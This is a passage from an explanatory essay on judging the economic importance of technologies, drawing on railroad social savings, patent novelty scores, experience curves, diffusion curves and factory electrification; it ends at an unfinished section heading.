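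Fogel had studied the terrain in detail and planned 37 new canals, 5,000 miles in all, that Americans might have dug if they had no railroads. He thought these would recover 30 per cent of the loss on trips from farm to market, but Donaldson and Hornbeck found in their 2013 draft that they would recover only 13 per cent of the total loss in farmland value. Ten miles by wagon cost as much as 375 to 475 miles by rail or water, so being close to a station or dock mattered enormously, and railroads reached many more places than canals could.

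*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) studies manufacturing and finds a much larger effect. In the average county, manufacturers spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of sales. Hornbeck and Rotemberg take the gap as a sign that firms were producing too little, perhaps because they could not borrow or because they kept prices high. When a railroad encouraged such a firm to expand, the extra goods were worth more than the extra inputs. Fogel's formula omits this gain because it counts only the saving on transport.

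They estimate that, with the same population, American productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 per cent lower without railroads, on top of Fogel's 2.7 per cent for transport. The two losses together are about three times his estimate. If fewer immigrants had come, so that the population was smaller but workers were no worse off, the loss would have been 27 per cent. Much of this larger loss reflects the smaller population rather than lower incomes.

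Both results assume that the whole gap between sales and spending is a missed opportunity, so any costs the census failed to record would make the true gain smaller. But the objection to Fogel's method doesn't depend on the exact size of the gap, because a social saving is no longer an upper limit if the technology also expands other industries that were too small.

The same study estimates that railroad companies captured only 7 per cent of the social return on their capital, so an analyst who judged railroads by company profits would have missed nearly all of their value.

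### Choosing the alternative

Fogel's two calculations for long-distance farm trade, $4 billion against wagons and $70 million against boats, differ by a factor of nearly sixty, although the railroads are the same in both. Anyone can make a technology look revolutionary by comparing it with a weak rival, and it is easy to do this by accident because the strongest rival has often fallen out of use. For example, seven of the important eastern and southern markets in Fogel's study were on waterways that people had stopped using because of competition from railroads.

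The fair comparison is with the best alternative people could have arranged without the technology, even if it combines several methods. Fogel's alternative to railroads used boats for most of the journey, wagons for the last few miles and warehouses for the winter. The alternative can include improvements to the old technology, such as Fogel's extra canals, but the analyst should show that somebody could have built them and what they would have cost.

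The best alternative also depends on the place. Railroads saved 20 to 40 per cent of national income in Mexico and Brazil shortly before the First World War, according to studies that Leunig reviews. The savings were probably this large because neither country had many canals. Even within the United States, Fishlow traced only 8 per cent of the social saving to the main lines. They carried much of the traffic but often ran beside good waterways, while lines with less traffic replaced wagons.

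Gerben Bakker's figures for cinema in 1938 vary in the same way. Compared with live entertainment, cinema saved 2.3 per cent of national output in the United States, 1.37 per cent in France and 0.32 per cent in Britain. Live shows were much cheaper in Britain, so British audiences had a better alternative. In France the main difference was taste, since most films were in English and the French kept going to live shows in their own language.

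The date of the test matters as much. Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that steam engines were worth only about 0.2 per cent of British output in 1800, when water power could still do much of the same work. Dan Bogart put the value of turnpikes, or toll roads, at no less than 1.65 per cent of national income in 1815. Someone who applied the product test in 1800 would have ranked better roads far above steam. That ranking could have been correct then, but steam engines kept improving, while the number of rivers that could turn water wheels was limited.

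Some technologies eventually have no close substitutes. Bekar and colleagues include this among their six criteria for a general-purpose technology and give electricity as an example, since most of the devices it powers could not work without it.

### Novelty and usefulness

An invention can do something nothing else can and still be of little use. In 1783 the hot-air balloon let people fly for the first time, but for decades they used it for little except drawing crowds, studying the weather and watching enemy troops.

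Modest-looking changes can be worth far more. Ford cut the price of the Model T from $960 in 1909 to $360 in 1916 by reorganising how workers built it. After adjusting for inflation, Leunig multiplies the saving by the 577,036 cars sold in 1916 and gets $453 million, or about 1 per cent of American output. This figure is too high by his own argument about demand, because many of those buyers would not have bought a car at the old price. Still, the production line did more for the economy in seven years than many famous inventions did in their first fifty.

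Researchers can now measure novelty on a large scale. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) compared the full text of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. It looked for patents that were unlike earlier ones but similar to later ones, on the theory that a breakthrough departs from earlier work and influences later inventors.

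Researchers more often count how many later patents cite an invention, but the patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. By 2018, Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent had only ten citations, while a 2002 patent granted to a five-year-old for a way of swinging on a swing had eleven, including several from patents on proteins that bind to DNA.

The text method starts by giving each word or phrase in a patent a weight:

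> Weight = share of the patent's words × log (number of earlier patents ÷ (1 + number of earlier patents that use the term))

A term scores highly if the patent uses it often and earlier patents rarely did. The usual version of this formula counts later patents too, which would lower the score of a new term that became widely used. For example, Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", but the usual formula would give the phrase a low score because tens of thousands of later patents also used it.

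Kelly and colleagues then compare the weighted words of two patents and give the pair a similarity score from 0, for no terms in common, to 1, for the same terms in the same proportions. The median pair scores 0.078. Finally, they add up each patent's similarity to later patents and divide by its total similarity to those of the previous five years:

> Importance = similarity to later patents ÷ similarity to earlier patents

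Tesla's patent scores well because alternating current was new in 1888 and common afterwards. A 1990 General Motors patent for an alternating-current ignition system scores lower because it resembles both earlier and later patents. Elias Howe's 1846 sewing-machine patent had no close matches in the five years before it and sixteen in the five years after. Patents with scores in the top tenth count as breakthroughs.

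To check the measure, Kelly and colleagues scored about 250 historically famous patents. On average, these ranked above 74 per cent of all patents. This is well above chance, but it means that at least one in six fell outside the top tenth. The patents for pasteurisation and Morse code ranked in the bottom fifth.

A patent's score helps predict how often later patents will cite it, and high-scoring patents also tend to be worth more to the companies that own them. The yearly counts of breakthroughs show three waves, which Kelly and colleagues attribute in the published article (2021) to electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980. They also reported in a 2018 draft that these counts strongly predict productivity, both for the whole economy and for individual industries.

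The scores have weaknesses that matter for the product test. If companies in one field start patenting more, as software companies did, earlier patents in that field will seem more influential even if the inventions are no better. The scores also depend on how the texts are compared. In *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics*, Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2025) checked several methods against people's judgements of which patents were alike. Newer language models clearly beat standard word-weighting, which Kelly and colleagues adapted. In a 2024 version of the paper, Ganguli, Lin and colleagues warn that choosing a method without checking it can blur a long-run trend or even reverse it.

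Even a perfect score would only show that an invention was new and that other inventors followed it. The score doesn't account for the price of the next best alternative or how many people needed the job done. A high score is therefore a good reason to investigate a technology, but the analyst still has to make Fogel's kind of comparison. Nor should a low score rule a technology out, since Morse code scores badly but helped the telegraph do something no ship or horse could.

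## Testing the production process: does it become cheap?

A useful new product helps few people until somebody can make it in quantity. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould produced a substance that killed bacteria, which he named penicillin. In 1941 doctors in Oxford gave it to a policeman with a severe infection. He began to recover, but they ran out of the drug and he died. Penicillin had passed the product test, but nobody could yet make it in bulk. During the war, American firms learned to grow the mould in deep, stirred tanks instead of shallow vessels, and the price of a dose fell from about $20 in 1943 to less than a dollar in 1946.

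Historians often place a technology's turning point at the first cheap method of production, which can come long after the first working example. Smiths had made steel for many centuries before Henry Bessemer announced in 1856 that he could make it by blowing air through molten iron. American steel rails cost more than $160 a ton in 1867 and less than $20 in 1898. Prices in general fell by more than half over those years, so cheaper steelmaking explains only part of the drop. But railways could now afford to lay steel rails where they had used iron.

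Forecasters who concentrate on discoveries can miss the stage when a technology becomes cheap to produce. According to *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, MIT's magazine *Technology Review* has a poor record of predicting breakthroughs, probably because it emphasised scientific advances. The paper suggests that forecasters might do better by monitoring how technologies become economically feasible.

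To apply the cost test, an analyst has to find out how far the price has fallen and why. A price can fall because a patent expires, a government pays part of the bill or sellers accept lower profits, and none of these makes the product easier to produce.

### From better products to better factories

In the 1970s William Abernathy and James Utterback proposed a model of when production becomes cheap. Utterback explains in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* that a new industry moves through three phases.

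| | Fluid | Transitional | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms compete on | What the product can do | Variations on the product | Cost |
| Most innovation is in | The product | The production process | Small improvements to both |
| Factories use | Skilled workers and general-purpose tools | Some automated steps | Specialised, mostly automatic equipment |
| Price | High | Often falling fast | Low |

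At first nobody knows what customers want, so firms try many designs and keep their factories flexible. Eventually one design, which Abernathy and Utterback called the dominant design, wins most of the market. Once firms expect to make the same thing for years, it pays to build expensive machinery that can make nothing else.

Ford followed this path closely. Between 1905 and 1909 it sold cars with five different engines, which craftsmen made with ordinary machine tools. Then it settled on the Model T, and within 15 years it was making two million engines of that design a year, in what people regarded as the most efficient factory in the world. By 1916 it had already cut the car's price by more than 60 per cent.

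Firms do not simply start with the cheap process, because a firm that perfects production too early can be left with a product customers no longer want. The early semiconductor industry is an example. Eight of its 13 major product innovations between 1950 and 1968 came in the first seven years, when firms made less than 5 per cent of the period's total sales. Three established makers of vacuum tubes concentrated on improving production, while three newcomers, including Texas Instruments, concentrated on new products. By 1966 the newcomers had 42 per cent of the market and the established firms had 18 per cent.

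The model does not fit every industry. *Technology Life-Cycles in the Energy Sector* (Huenteler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) used citations between patents to trace the main line of innovation in solar and wind power from 1963 to 2009. Solar power fitted the model, with early work on the cell followed by a surge of work on how to manufacture it. In wind power, engineers kept working on the product, moving from one part of the turbine to another. A solar module has few components, and factories make cells in batches of thousands. A large wind turbine has several thousand components, many of them moving, and manufacturers often adapt it to its site.

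Wind turbines became cheaper even without a shift towards process innovation. Their cost fell by about 4 per cent a year in the Danish price series used in *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). So such a shift is a useful sign that a mass-produced good is about to become cheap, but a technology can pass the cost test without one.

Dominant designs are also hard to identify. Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, reviewed the studies and found that researchers disagreed about what to count. One influential definition requires a design to hold more than half of new sales for at least four years, so nobody can identify a dominant design until those years have passed. Abernathy himself found a dominant car engine in 1902, when internal combustion beat steam and electricity, and another in the 1930s, when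 the V-8 beat other arrangements of cylinders. By one count, aircraft had a dominant design only from 1933 to 1942, and then became more varied again. Researchers also disagree about whether a dominant design causes an industry to change or results from the change.

The broadest recent test gives Abernathy and Utterback's model some support. Davison (2026), in *Product and Process Innovation in the U.S. from 1980-2015*, used machine learning to sort patent claims into products and processes. The share of process claims was low when a firm's products were new, highest in the middle of their life and intermediate at the end, roughly as the model predicts. But this pattern disappears when Davison uses other researchers' classifications.

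The disagreement comes from the same ambiguity in the word "process" that caused trouble with the printing press. *Measuring Product and Process Innovation from 1980-2015* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a machine that the chipmaker Micron patented for heating and cooling chips during manufacture. The US patent office's definitions make it a product because it is a machine, but Davison counts it as a process because Micron uses it and does not sell it. Davison's definition is better for the cost test. Patents are still an indirect measure, because a firm can keep a production method secret and a patent count does not measure how much money each patent saved.

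### The experience curve

Prices are more direct evidence, and they often follow a simple pattern. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this relationship the experience curve, or Wright's law:

> C(x) = C(1) × x^(−b)

Here C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of unit number x, and b measures how steeply costs fall. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate, the percentage saved with each doubling, is therefore:

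> Learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

For a learning rate of 20 per cent, 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the costs are as follows.

| Doublings | Units made so far | Cost of the latest unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100.00 |
| 1 | 2 | $80.00 |
| 2 | 4 | $64.00 |
| 5 | 32 | $32.77 |
| 10 | 1,024 | $10.74 |

Ten doublings of cumulative output cut the cost per unit by 89 per cent. The first doubling takes one extra unit and lowers that cost by $20, while the tenth takes 512 extra units and lowers it by only $2.68. Output of a new product can double several times in a few years, but output of an old one such as cement may take decades to double again.

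Small differences in the learning rate lead to large differences in cost. After ten doublings of cumulative production, a unit that initially cost $100 would cost $19.69 at a learning rate of 15 per cent and $5.63 at 25 per cent. A few years of data may not be enough to tell these rates apart.

The formula does not explain why costs fall. Workers get faster with practice, but Utterback argues that managers also have to change the design, the equipment and the materials, and that these decisions determine how quickly costs fall. Larger factories also often have lower unit costs, regardless of their workers' experience.

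### How well the curves forecast

Researchers test forecasting methods by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and beer. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, did nearly as well.

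The two laws perform alike because production usually grows at a fairly steady rate. Suppose the total number of units ever made grows by 25 per cent a year, doubling about every 3.1 years. With a learning rate of 20 per cent, cost then falls by about 7 per cent a year, and a graph of cost against time fits as well as a graph of cost against production. Their predictions differ only when growth in production speeds up or slows down sharply.

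Farmer and Lafond then worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treat each year's change in cost as a steady trend plus a random shock, and they assume that the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version of their model:

> Expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The error is measured in the natural logarithm of the cost. K is the typical size of one year's shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend.

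Suppose K is 0.1, or roughly 10 per cent a year. A forecaster with five past changes who looks 20 years ahead should expect a typical error of 1.0, or a factor of about 2.7. With 20 past changes, the factor falls to about 1.9. This matters most for young technologies, because they have the shortest records and people want the longest forecasts for them.

Farmer and Lafond tested a version of this model on more than 6,000 hindcasts and found that it described the real errors well, so they could attach probabilities to a forecast. In 2015 they gave about a 5 per cent chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

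Experts' cost forecasts have often been worse. Solar power was cheaper in 2019 than experts had expected it to be in 2030, according to the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment's *National Objectives, Technology Criticality, and Technology Assessment*. It was also cheaper than an estimate based on an experience curve. But for several decades, experts' forecasts for nuclear power in the United States were only about a third of the actual cost.

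The way the technologies were selected is a reason to trust the curves less than these tests suggest. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined cane sugar. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data on both cost and production, which excludes products that failed quickly. The tests are therefore good evidence that a technology already getting cheaper will probably continue to do so, but poor evidence that a new technology will start.

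The other reason is that hindcasts of Wright's law usually take later production as known. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested error ranges for experience curves on 51 products and found that the ranges worked reasonably well, but they gave the model the true production figures for the forecast years. A real forecaster has to guess how many units people will buy, which may be harder than forecasting cost.

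A forecaster must also decide whose experience to count in each experience curve. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) studies electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Manufacturers in China and the West both make the two main designs, which gives four groups. These groups share one curve if they all learn from one another and have four separate curves if none do.

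In the earlier example, the first unit costs $100 and the learning rate is 20 per cent. If the four groups share everything they learn, their 1,024th unit costs $10.74. If each group starts from scratch and makes 256 units alone, it completes only eight doublings rather than ten, and its 256th unit costs $16.78, which is 56 per cent more. Trade barriers could therefore make a technology more expensive even if total production stayed the same.

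Most of the cost of an electrolysis project is in supporting equipment, engineering and construction, rather than in the part that splits the water. Atouife and Jenkins think much of the experience with this work may stay in the country where it is gained, because it depends on local permits, workers and contractors. The same may be true of nuclear power, whose costs have risen in most of the world but seem to have fallen in South Korea.

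### Does more production cause lower costs?

Governments often subsidise a new technology in the hope that more production will make it cheap. The experience curve seems to support this, but it would look much the same if falling prices caused production to rise. For example, better materials from another industry could lower a product's price even if its makers learned nothing, and production would rise because people would buy more of it.

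To separate these explanations, researchers need a period in which production rose for reasons other than price. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used the Second World War, when American arms production depended mainly on what the armed forces needed. They collected monthly records of labour per unit for 152 series of ships, aircraft and vehicles, and overall cost changes for more than 500 products.

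Wartime production also helps explain why goods come to need less labour, because output rose very fast and then fell. Ford's output of one armoured car reached 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. Even then, the hours of work needed for each car kept falling, so high monthly output cannot have been the only cause, and accumulated experience or the passage of time must have mattered too.

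Across all the data, Lafond and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a time trend that would have continued anyway. If the same split applied to a product with an apparent learning rate of 20 per cent, doubling its production would by itself cut the cost by about 11 per cent. That still supports subsidies for some technologies, but a government that assumed the full 20 per cent would greatly overestimate their effect.

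The half-and-half split is an average across products that varied a great deal. "Experience" in this study includes anything that grows along with production, such as research or better machines. An earlier study of Liberty ships, the cargo vessels that American yards built in great numbers, attributed most of the improvement to learning. Peter Thompson later used better data on equipment and found that investment in machinery explained most of the improvement. A government that pays for extra units without paying for new equipment might therefore get less improvement than the curve predicts.

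### Pricing the service instead of the device

These calculations depend on choosing the right unit. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) reports that the cost of the Model T followed Wright's law quite well, but Ford's later models performed better and cost more. An analyst who tracked only the price of "a Ford" would wrongly conclude that the company had become worse at making cars.

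People buy candles, lamp oil and bulbs for their light, so the economist William Nordhaus estimated the price of light itself, going back to Babylonian times, in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994). He found that conventional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

Such an index follows the prices of the things people buy. When households switch from candles to oil lamps, statisticians usually add the lamps at their current price and track that price from then on. If a lamp gives ten times as much light as candles for the same money, that improvement never enters the index.

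The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a product improves but keeps its name. Between 1909 and 1955 the price of a 60-watt bulb fell from $1.60 to 20 cents, a factor of eight. Utterback reports that the bulb's light output also rose by 175 per cent, so the price per unit of light fell by a factor of 22, even before adjusting for inflation. Because the bulb still used 60 watts, each unit of light also took 64 per cent less electricity, a saving not included in the bulb's price.

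Prices from different centuries are also hard to compare because the value of money changes. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) presents Nordhaus's figures as the working time needed to pay for a fixed amount of light. A lumen is a unit of visible light, and 1,000 lumen-hours is roughly what an old 60-watt bulb gives in an hour and a quarter. Working time is a good measure of what people can afford, but it also falls when wages rise for reasons unrelated to lighting. If wages doubled and lamps stayed the same, people would work half as long for the same light. An analyst judging the production process should therefore also check the price after inflation.

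The right service to price is sometimes hard to define. The price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956, in 2013 dollars ($256 at the time), to 82 cents in 2013. But a household wants electricity whenever it switches on the kettle, including at night. The rest of a solar installation has not become cheaper as quickly as the modules, and Nagy and colleagues left storage out of their forecast of the cost of solar electricity. The fall in module prices therefore overstates how much cheaper a dependable supply of electricity became.

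### The shipping container

A cheaper process can change the world without giving consumers any new product. Before the 1950s, dockworkers loaded most general cargo by hand, one sack, crate or barrel at a time. In 1956 the American haulier Malcom McLean sent a ship from Newark to Houston with 58 large metal boxes on deck, which cranes could lift straight from lorries. Loading loose cargo cost nearly $6 a ton, and McLean's company put the cost of loading its boxes at about 16 cents a ton.

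The container would have scored low on the product test, because the goods inside were the same as before and ships had carried cargo between those ports for generations. Loading was only part of the cost of a journey, so the total saving was proportionally smaller than these figures, but it applied to almost any manufactured good. In his essay for the Institute of Economic Affairs, Tim Harford says that this simple box transformed trade more than the World Trade Organization could. He puts barbed wire in the same group because it made fencing cheap enough for settlers to enclose the American West.

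The result depends on which technology the analyst names, as it did with the press and the printed book. The cost of moving a ton of goods by sea mattered much more than the price of a shipping container.

### Perez's conditions for a key input

Cheap transport and cheap steel affected so many industries because other producers used them as inputs. The economist Carlota Perez has argued that each great wave of technological change depends on a key input of this kind, such as steel, oil or the microchip. She says its cost must be low and falling compared with other inputs, its supply must seem ample for a long time to come, and it must have many uses. Bekar and colleagues connect their work on general-purpose technologies to a 1988 study by Perez and Christopher Freeman, who called such a group of technologies and its supporting structure a "techno-economic paradigm".

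The condition about supply matters because past prices can miss a future shortage of materials. A material can be cheap while people use little of it and become expensive as demand grows, as parchment would have done if printers had relied on it. One of the two main types of electrolyser needs platinum and iridium, which are scarce. Its makers might cut costs a great deal as they gain experience, then find that their own demand was pushing up the price of these metals, unless they learned to use less of them.

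Penicillin meets the first two conditions but not the third, since it has few uses outside medicine. It still saved a great many lives, so Perez's conditions are better for identifying inputs that reorganise a whole economy than for judging whether a technology matters.

Coal is a harder case for Perez. It was abundant and had many uses, but Farmer and Lafond report that its inflation-adjusted price has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Most buyers, however, wanted coal for the heat, motion or electricity it could provide. The cost of building coal-fired power stations fell considerably after the first ones opened, so electricity from coal could become cheaper without a fall in the price of coal.

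## Testing social diffusion: who uses it, how much, and what changes?

Electric power reached American factories long before it changed them. Thomas Edison began selling it in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. But *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that electric motors still made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899. An analyst who knows only when people started using a technology therefore knows very little about its diffusion. Judging diffusion requires measuring four things.

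| Measure | What to count | Example: electric motors in factories |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adopters | Possible users who use it at all | Factories with at least one motor |
| Intensity of use | How much each adopter uses it | The share of a factory's machines that motors drive |
| Range of uses | The jobs it does and the industries that use it | Looms, printing presses, cranes |
| Reorganisation | Changes in work, law and habit | Machines arranged in the order of the work |

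These measures can give very different impressions. Suppose 60 per cent of offices own a machine, and each runs it for one hour in a 40-hour week. A newspaper could correctly report that most offices have adopted the machine, although it runs for only 1.5 per cent of all office hours.

"Range of uses" can mean how many kinds of users a technology has or how many kinds of jobs it does, and Ding and Dafoe separate the two. Almost every industry needs screws, but screws only fasten things together. Computers have many users and also do many different jobs.

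### The S-shaped curve

The share of adopters usually rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as fewer people are left to adopt. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, made this pattern famous among economists. He studied how American farmers switched to hybrid seed, which breeders produce by crossing selected lines of corn, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the figures for each state and district. The curve was the logistic curve:

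> S(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

S(t) is the share at time t, K is the ceiling that the share eventually approaches, t₀ is the date when it reaches half the ceiling, and r is the growth rate. While the share is still small, it grows by roughly r each year, so an r of 0.14 means growth of about 15 per cent a year. Rearranging the formula gives a straight line:

> ln(S ÷ (K − S)) = r(t − t₀)

When the share is at 10 per cent of its ceiling, the left-hand side is ln(1/9), or about −2.2. At 90 per cent it is ln(9), or about 2.2. It has to rise by 4.4 in between, and it rises by r each year:

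> Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling ≈ 4.4 ÷ r

Electric motors, for example, accounted for about 5 per cent of factory power in 1899 and 78 per cent in 1929. If the ceiling is 100 per cent, the left-hand side of the straight-line formula rises from −2.94 to 1.27 over those thirty years, so r is about 0.14. The time from 10 to 90 per cent is then 4.4 ÷ 0.14, or about 31 years.

The curve is much less reliable for forecasting. Devine also puts motors' share of factory power in 1909 at 25 per cent. A forecaster that year who had only this figure and the one for 1899 would have calculated an r of 0.18 and predicted a share of 93 per cent by 1929. The forecaster would also have had to guess the ceiling, because curves with low and high ceilings fit early figures almost equally well.

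Analysts also tend to draw these curves for technologies that succeeded. In the preface to Nakicenovic and Grübler (1991), *Diffusion of Technologies and Social Behavior*, the geographer Torsten Hägerstrand recalls Gabriel Tarde's 1890 observation that people imitate only a tiny fraction of all inventions. A technology that 2 per cent of people use may be at the bottom of an S-shaped curve or already as popular as it will ever be.

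### Who adopts, and when

Griliches summarised each area's curve with three numbers: its origin, slope and ceiling. The origin was the date when hybrid seed covered 10 per cent of the corn land (Stokey, 2018, *Technology Diffusion*). Areas started at different dates partly because breeders had to develop hybrids that suited local conditions, and seed companies then had to start selling there. Farmers in late areas may have had no suitable seed to buy, so they were not necessarily more cautious than farmers in early ones.

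Sociologists paid more attention to the farmers. In the 1940s Bryce Ryan of Iowa State studied how Iowa farmers had learned about hybrid corn and decided to plant it, according to Living History Farm's *Diffusion of Information*. Everett Rogers built a general theory from such research in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He described diffusion as the spread of news about an innovation through a social system over time, and he grouped adopters by how early they tried it, from "innovators" to "laggards".

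One explanation for the S shape is that adoption works like an epidemic. People learn about a technology from those who already use it, so it spreads fastest when there are many users to learn from and many people who have yet to adopt it. Another is that people differ in how much they would gain from it. A machine may be profitable for a large farm but too expensive for a small one, so more farms buy it as the price falls. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, describes both models. The difference matters because a publicity campaign could speed up adoption if people are waiting to learn about the machine, but would do little for farmers who cannot afford it.

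Robinson, Borrás and Boon (2024), in *Reimagining Diffusion*, report that Rogers's curves fit radios and televisions well but are less suitable for innovations that are not market products. Critics also object that Rogers treated an innovation as fixed while it spread and neglected the changes it caused in society. The fourth measure, reorganisation, is meant to record those changes. A radically new technology may require people to abolish old rules and write new ones, and a count of buyers would not show this.

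### Early arrival and light use

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Comin and Hobijn concluded that differences in these delays could account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

Comin and Hobijn often had no record of when a country first used a technology, so they inferred the date from later figures. Use of a technology tends to grow very fast just after it arrives and then settle into a steadier trend, so if growth is still slowing sharply, the technology probably arrived recently. Their 2008 draft uses this method to date the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. They left about a third of the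 country-technology pairs out of their results because the method gave implausible or imprecise dates for them.

The delays have become shorter. In the draft, the average delay was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented, and this trend began long before computers. A country can still adopt a technology early but use very little of it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates the delay and the intensity of use separately for 25 technologies. The table shows six of them, with intensity converted from logarithms to percentages.

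| Technology | Invention | Average delay (years) | Average intensity (Western countries = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 71% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

Over two centuries, poor countries considerably reduced their delay in getting new technologies but fell further behind rich countries in how much they used them. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47 per cent as intensively as Western ones. Western incomes were 1.9 times non-Western incomes in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, and Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in technology use can account for about three-quarters of the increase in this gap. Late arrival of technologies contributed most in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use contributed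 most in the twentieth.

That calculation relies on a model of how technology raises income, but poverty also reduces the use of technology. Comin and Mestieri account for this by assuming that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income, and they get similar results when they relax the assumption. They do not try to explain why poor countries use technology so little.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, also fits intensity of use badly. This is not surprising, because the share of households with electricity cannot exceed 100 per cent, but a household that has it can keep buying appliances.

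Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies, including solar power and mobile networks. They found that developing countries used 4G, the fourth generation of mobile networks, 35 per cent *more* intensively than advanced ones. The *World Intellectual Property Report* (2026) from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, announced that gaps in intensity were narrowing. But Fink and colleagues measured 4G by the number of people a network covers, and someone can live within range of a mast without owning a phone. The only technologies in their data from after 1990 are three generations of mobile network, all measured this way. Their evidence that the newest technologies have reversed the trend is therefore about access rather than use.

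Their delays also depend on the starting date they choose for each technology. They date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009 and find an average delay of two years. They date solar power from a laboratory's silicon cell in 1954 and find a delay of 56 years. Solar power probably did spread more slowly, but part of the difference comes from comparing a finished service with an early invention.

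### How American factories took up electricity

Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts ran from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. If a shaft or the engine broke, work stopped in the whole room and sometimes the whole factory.

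The first electric motors produced less than one horsepower each, too little for most of this work. Frank Sprague introduced reliable larger ones in 1885. By 1889 manufacturers had installed about 15,000 horsepower of electric motors, roughly 0.25 per cent of their total power. Printers and clothing and textile makers were among the first to buy them because they needed clean, steady power that was easy to control.

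At first, factory owners mostly used electric motors to turn the old shafts. A textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, put motors in the basement beside the steam engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing belts. This setup was useful where cheap water power was some distance away, since wires could carry the electricity to the mill. A factory with a large and efficient steam engine had little reason to change.

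In the 1890s engineers began to use "group drive", which gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady used 43 motors in about 40 workshops. Managers could now shut down one workshop while the others kept running, and they could build wings at right angles to the main building. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of a factory's coal. But fuel was only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so even a 25 per cent saving would have lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent.

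The last step, "unit drive", gave every machine its own motor. This looked wasteful because each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest load, whereas a shared motor only had to handle the average load. Together, the separate motors could need five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor. Even so, by 1904 most engineers expected that nearly all large tools would end up with their own motors.

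The main benefit of electric motors was the freedom to rearrange the factory. Without overhead shafts, managers could place machines in the order the work passed between them. Travelling cranes could reach any part of the floor, and roofs could be lighter. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses without enlarging its building. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University told fellow engineers that factories often gained 20 or 30 per cent in output with the same space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said that he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

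Electric motors supplied 25 per cent of factory power in 1909, had overtaken steam by 1920 and supplied 78 per cent in 1929. Output per hour worked in American manufacturing grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 per cent a year afterwards. It rose by 72 per cent in the 1920s alone. Output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years, but rose by half in the 1920s.

The economic historian Paul David brought this story to a wider audience in 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for measured productivity. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David compared the computer to the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. As History News Network retells his argument, light bulbs existed by 1879 and generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. David and Wright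 (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the faster productivity growth after the First World War to a new kind of factory based on electric power, which saved both capital and labour. Productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries.

### How far the factory story applies elsewhere

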